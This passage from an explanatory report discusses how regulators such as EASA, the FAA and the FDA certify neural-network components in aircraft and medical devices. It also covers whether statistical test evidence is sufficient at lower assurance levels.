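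Article 15 of the EU AI Act also does not apply directly to aircraft or cars. The Act instead works through the existing laws for those products. EASA (2026) explains that Article 108 does this for aviation, which led to EASA's proposed rules. The text passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

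### What regulators have accepted so far

The clearest precedent in aviation is a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of a slower algorithm. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved this evidence as a means of showing compliance. They don't mention any proof about the network's outputs.

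Visual traffic detection would be a bigger step. The Swiss company Daedalean has developed camera systems that warn pilots of other aircraft, and AIN (2025) reported that the company was seeking level C approval from both agencies. In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites an EASA manager who thought a traffic detection system might be approved early in 2026, with continued safety assessment in service. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway-overrun warnings to be approved first.

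There is no sign that either has happened. When EASA described its AI work to Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026, it listed guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved component.

The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for medical images. The usual evidence is the device's accuracy on patient data, and a clinician normally makes the final decision.

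### Whether statistics should be enough at lower levels

Some engineers think test statistics should be enough for less critical functions. Cofer points out that level D already treats ordinary software as a black box, since it requires tests showing that the software does what was specified but very little evidence of how it works inside. Demanding more of a network would be inconsistent unless networks fail in worse ways.

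The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) has built an audit scheme on this idea. The developer defines the application domain statistically, sets minimum performance according to the risk, and tests the model on independently drawn data. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) also favours statistical certification, arguing that formal verification can't handle networks with more than a few thousand neurons and requires access to the weights. The claim about size is too strong, since α,β-CROWN has produced proofs for VGG-16, although those proofs are only local. Access to the weights can be a problem because suppliers sometimes keep them secret.

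The amount of testing is also manageable at these levels. Rules for large aircraft allow a major failure at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without such a failure, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would complete in one year. The limit for hazardous failures is one in 10 million hours, which the same fleet would need 100 years to show.

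DO-178C gives no credit for estimated software failure rates because its writers didn't trust the available ways of calculating them. A failure rate also doesn't show which inputs cause the failures. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* stresses that certification also covers equipment faults, invalid inputs and degraded sensors. These are rare in service, so a model can do badly on all of them and still have an excellent average.

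NASA listed the possible kinds of evidence in a 2024 report but didn't say how much is enough at each level, which is what the dispute is about. The case for accepting statistical evidence looks convincing at level D. A bad altitude recommendation, for example, wastes some fuel, and the pilot can reject it. At level C, the strength of the case depends on the component's function. A traffic detector that misses one aircraft in 1,000 might be acceptable if the misses are random, but much less so if the missed aircraft are all small gliders against a bright sky, even though the overall miss rate is the same.
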